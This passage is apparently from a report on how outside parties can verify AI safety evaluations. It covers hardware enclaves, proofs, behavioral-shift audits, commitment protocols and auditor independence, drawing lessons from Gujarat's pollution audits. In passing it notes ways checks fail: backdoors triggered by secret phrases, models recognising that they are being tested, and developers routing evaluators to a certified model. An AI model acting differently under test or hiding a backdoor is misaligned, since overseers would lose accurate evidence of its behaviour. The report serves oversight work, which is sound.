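The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit numbers to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It used an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU. At that speed, fifty tasks of 16,384 tokens would take about five days. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave relative to the GPU. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model.

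Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as five times. They noted in 2025 that these enclaves could not span several GPUs, which the largest models need. If hardware makers remove that limit, enclaves look like the more practical way to test a full-sized model, because they can run it in its normal arithmetic. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also lists enclaves among the tools for letting outsiders study a model's internal activity while protecting its weights.

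Enclaves require more trust than mathematical proofs do. Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which for the prototype was Amazon's cloud business. That includes trusting it to keep its signing keys safe and its chips resistant to attack. Researchers have published several attacks on enclaves. The parties could run the same test on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But each enclave would hold a copy of the model and the questions, so adding enclaves would give a thief more places to steal them from.

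Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a hardware maker, but they do depend on correct software. A computer has checked the mathematical proof that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but the developers have only tested the programs that carry it out.

### Is it still the same model?

Companies can save money by changing a model after testing it. Song lists several ways to do this that customers can't see, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high or cutting the time the model spends reasoning. Even if the company doesn't attach proofs or signatures to the model's answers, an evaluator can compare the model's behaviour during testing with its behaviour afterwards.

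Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this with bets, much like the adaptive audits described earlier. An evaluator collects answers from the certified model. Later it poses as a customer, sends prompts to the model on sale, and has a program score both sets of answers for one behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier answers, tries to tell the two sets apart. For each pair of answers, the evaluator's money is multiplied by

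(1 + φ(old) − φ(new)) / e^ε,

where φ is the network's output for an answer's score and ε is the amount of change the evaluator will tolerate.

Suppose the evaluator tolerates no change, so ε is zero. If the network gives 0.3 for the old answer and −0.1 for the new one, the money grows by a factor of 1.4, and nine such results in a row turn $1 into more than $20. If the behaviour hasn't changed, φ has the same average for both models, so the bets are fair. As in the earlier audits, stopping at $20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. If the behaviour has changed by more than ε, the test will eventually detect it, provided the network learns well enough.

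Richter and colleagues tested the method by removing the safety training from versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, making ten altered copies of each. With up to 2,000 answers per test, they detected almost 80 percent of the changes even in the copies closest to the original, and false alarms stayed below 4 percent. They also retrained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and a strict version of the test caught all five changes. One of the retrained models was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less, so a developer can weaken a model's safety by accident.

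The test can miss rare changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. It also covers only the behaviour that the evaluator scores, so a finding that toxicity is unchanged doesn't show that the model's answers about biology are unchanged. And if the company recognises the evaluator's account, it can send the evaluator's prompts to the certified model while giving other users a different one.

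Evaluators who hold the weights can use a much more sensitive test. MATS, a research training programme, lists a method called Activation-DiFR that compares compressed records of a model's internal activity. It distinguishes a model from a 4-bit copy almost perfectly using two output tokens. Customers can't use this check because, as Song points out, it requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. The European Commission might be able to, since its new rules allow it to ask for the weights.

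### "7 of 50" under a protocol

Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator combine these tools:

1. The developer commits to the model's weights, instructions and safeguards. The evaluator commits to a secret pool of 500 tasks and to the scoring code. Both commit to a plan: fifty tasks, one attempt each, a list of tools, and the score above which the developer would no longer call the risk low.
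2. Each side commits to a secret random number, and then both reveal their numbers. The sum determines which fifty tasks the model gets and the seed for its random choices. Neither side can steer the draw, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.
3. An enclave checks the model, tasks and code against the commitments, and runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the fingerprints, the plan and the score of 7.
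5. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. Customers can check that the answers they receive carry the same fingerprint.

The party that reveals its number second can work out the result of the draw before the other party does, and might refuse to continue. The developer could also switch off the enclave during a bad run. The log should therefore record each draw when it starts, so readers can see which draws never finished.

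Drawing the seed also makes lucky scores harder to get. If the arithmetic is exact, as in Sable, the same weights, questions and seed always give the same answers. The developer could run the test a hundred times and get 7 every time. It would need a new draw to get a different score, and that draw would appear in the log. This works best for written questions, because outside tools may respond differently each time a model uses them.

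| Claim | What the protocol shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test as it describes | The enclave ran this code with these settings | Mistakes in the scoring code |
| The tested model is the model in use | The fingerprints match, if later answers carry a signature | Unsigned answers, and products with different safeguards |
| The testers did enough to bring out what the model can do | The model had one attempt and these tools | What it could do with ten attempts or better tools |
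| The developer left out no relevant result | This draw gave this score | Every run outside the protocol |
| Seven is a good reason to call the risk low | The developer chose its threshold beforehand | Whether the tasks and threshold reflect real harm |

The protocol gives good evidence for the first two claims and very little for the other three. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An attestation could even make a misleading score more convincing, because a developer could use private pilot runs to find a weak set-up, as it could with a register, and then get a genuine signature for the low score. The protocol also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

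### What would completeness take?

To prove that it left nothing out, a developer would have to account for every computer that could have run the model. A register of tests would show which runs it declared, but finding the others would require at least:

- a full inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones
- hardware on every chip that signs a record of each job and can't skip one
- a way to recognise a model after small changes, since altering one weight changes the whole fingerprint
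- a rule for deciding which jobs were safety tests

Proofs of training might eventually help recognise changed models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update to a model's weights, which could link one version to the next. The paper calls small add-ons to a fixed model the natural starting point, so proving the full training of a very large model is probably some way off.

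The inventory of GPUs would have to be almost complete. Solberg's software generates about 430 tokens a second on one GPU when it handles 32 requests together. At that rate, secretly repeating a test of fifty tasks, at 16,384 tokens each, would take roughly half an hour. If a company with 100,000 such GPUs logged 99.9 percent of them, the 100 unlogged GPUs could repeat the test about 4,800 times a day. Even if a larger model needed ten GPUs for half a day per run, they could repeat it 20 times a day.

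Sable, FlashProve and Attestable Audits verify the runs that a developer submits but do not search for others. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests that developers and governments may eventually want infrastructure to show each other that they have limited high-risk AI development. Such infrastructure would face the same problem of unlisted chips. As of 2026, logging across all of a company's hardware still appears to be an idea for the future.

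A developer could start by signing the logs on its testing team's computers, which would make it much harder to delete a run with alarming results.

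## Who makes sure that the auditor tells the truth?

Signed logs are only useful if somebody reads them and reports their contents honestly. A law can require a developer to prove its claims with an outside audit, but the audit may be worthless if the developer picks the auditor, pays it and decides what it sees. The auditor then depends on the developer for its next contract, which a strict report puts at risk.

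Audits can mislead even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors differ in how they judge thin evidence, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of finding it adequate. If a developer can sound out all five before hiring one, the chance that at least one will accept the evidence is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The developer can then pick a favorable auditor, just as it might pick a favorable test run. A law that forbids release without a favorable audit gives the developer even more reason to seek a lenient auditor.

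### Factory audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has had this problem with pollution audits. Since 1996, its high-risk factories have had to file an environmental audit every year, and a plant that doesn't file one can lose its water and electricity. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. On paper, the safeguards were strict: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

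In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings.

Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

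- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

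Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

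The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors signing up. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 percent of auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

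Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Honest audits changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was under one and a half times the limit.

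The new system did not fix missing reports. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants stayed out of auditing under the old one.

### Which part worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in that system got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But it began at the same time for everyone in the new system, so some other change that year could have caused the rise.

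Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A better-paid auditor who faces no checks can pocket the extra money or share it with the plant. Repeat checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything. This reasoning is plausible, and it means a government that copied only random assignment could not cite these results as evidence that its version would work.

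### Paid in access

Many AI evaluators are nonprofits, and some refuse the kind of payment that compromised Gujarat's auditors. METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, but it does accept model access and free computing credits from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that such benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI developers, and that people involved in one assessment had close personal relationships with company staff.

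A nonprofit auditor that loses a developer's fee can look for a donor, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. METR's assessments depend heavily on this cooperation. Its website lists 22 assessments up to September 2026, 19 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

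Other evaluators have ordinary business ties to developers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. NPR points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Combining such roles has gone badly before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

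Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can almost dictate terms to evaluators. A dispute at OpenAI suggests that a developer's power over its own staff matters too. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but evaluators need staff to tell them about tests the developer didn't report.

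### Comparing the remedies

Gujarat had already tried some of the usual remedies before the experiment began.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place | What happened in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | The developer doesn't pay its own auditor | The developer may still control access | Part of the successful package |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't shop for leniency | The same | Part of the successful package |
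| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Auditors have weaker ties to any one developer | Auditors still want the next client | A three-year limit didn't prevent false reports; nobody tested cooling-off |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors can't take part | Qualified auditors still depend on clients | Certified auditors filed the false reports |
| A body that inspects auditors | Auditors risk exposure and penalties | The body may be weak or captured | The regulator could punish auditors but mostly reviewed audits as a formality |
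| The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Readers learn about time limits and conflicts | Developers can refuse better terms | No equivalent |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the auditors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Auditors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

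Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would protect auditors better. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund, but the Forum's support for outside audits is qualified. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms use them "where appropriate". Public funding could also leave developers with some control, because a government institute with its own budget may still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

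Cooling-off periods can keep someone from auditing a former employer, or from joining a company soon after auditing it. The European Commission takes a milder approach with its own experts, weighing recent contracts without automatically disqualifying anyone. Shares are also a problem because former employees who become auditors often can't sell theirs for some time. An auditor in that position would lose money by delaying a release.

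California's future register of auditors is a form of accreditation, backed by the threat of removal. The United States went further with financial auditors. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put auditors of public companies under a nonprofit corporation that decides who may practise, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of auditors, although three former heads of the financial regulator testified in favour of it, and companies continued to hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

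The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, offers the lightest remedy. Its AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation and asks evaluators to answer questions about those conditions and their conflicts of interest. NPR reports that several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio's disclosure about its test of Astra shows what AEF-1 can do. Readers learned from it that the test was rushed, but SecureBio still ran the test. If every evaluator refused to work below the minimum, developers would have to offer better terms or release models untested. An evaluator that refused alone would probably be replaced by another.

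### Too few experts, too much money, and a captured referee

Strict independence rules could exclude most of the people able to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification bodies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. The shortage also limits random assignment of auditors. A biology specialist can't replace someone who tests hacking ability, and if only two groups are qualified for a task, choosing between them at random offers little protection.

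This is a good reason to start with narrow rules. An expert who recently left one developer could still audit another. Assignments could last for several years, which Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits where getting to know a client is expensive. Better terms may also ease shortages. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, probably because it paid well.

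Realistic tests can also be very expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that an evaluator who wanted to test models on unpublished software flaws would have to buy the flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Fifty such tasks would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone ran the model. A nonprofit funded by donations would struggle to pay that, though a fund of the size Koivula and Tlaie propose could. The Gujarat system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced estimated benefits of $7,300, but that estimate rests on strong assumptions and can't be used to value an AI audit.

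The hardest of these objections to answer is that the accrediting body could be captured. Most people who know enough to write its criteria work for developers or for evaluators that depend on developers. They could set a standard that is easy to pass, or one that only large consulting firms can afford to meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluations have already ended up helping the companies. An official seal would make a lenient audit more persuasive, so accreditation without repeat checks could leave the public worse informed. The checkers can also become corrupt. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the checkers in their experiment might have begun colluding with auditors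 if it had lasted longer.

### What would a repeat check measure?

Central payment and assignment could transfer to AI fairly directly, but the repeat check is much harder to copy. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same technology, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. AI evaluators have no such agreement. UK AISI's account of a discussion among evaluators lists several open questions: which measures to prioritise, including for elicitation; what information to share; and how flexible report templates should be. Nine countries and the European Union have been working on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance for outside evaluators.

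Two honest testers who use the same method can get different scores. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs by chance. If a model has a 14 percent chance of completing each of fifty tasks, two independent runs will differ by seven or more completed tasks about 6 percent of the time. With different tools, an auditor might count 7 completed tasks and a checker 20, even if both are honest.

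A checker can still find out whether the auditor reported its work accurately. It can rescore the transcripts and rerun the tasks with the same settings on a preserved copy of the model. Rescoring won't catch an auditor that ran the test several times and reported only the lowest score, but a pattern of higher scores across many reruns would suggest it, as it would for a developer. There are only a few leading AI developers, compared with the hundreds of plants to check in Gujarat, so the checker would need to rerun several tests from each audit to find such a pattern.

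An auditor can also report truthfully without having tried hard enough, and Gujarat's accuracy pay could make this problem worse. An auditor paid to agree with the checker would have a reason to copy the checker's methods, even if they were weak. If it worked harder and got 20 where a careless checker got 7, it would lose money for disagreeing. A better scheme would pay a bonus for each additional success that the checker can confirm from the transcript, on tasks that someone else has chosen. A recorded break-in is evidence that the model can do it, while a failure may only show that the auditor had poor tools.

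It would also be hard to keep the checks a surprise. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, but they didn't know when the colleges would arrive. An AI developer that has to switch on a checker's access knows when the check begins. A checker that already held a sealed copy of the model could choose the date itself, though the model might still recognise the test.
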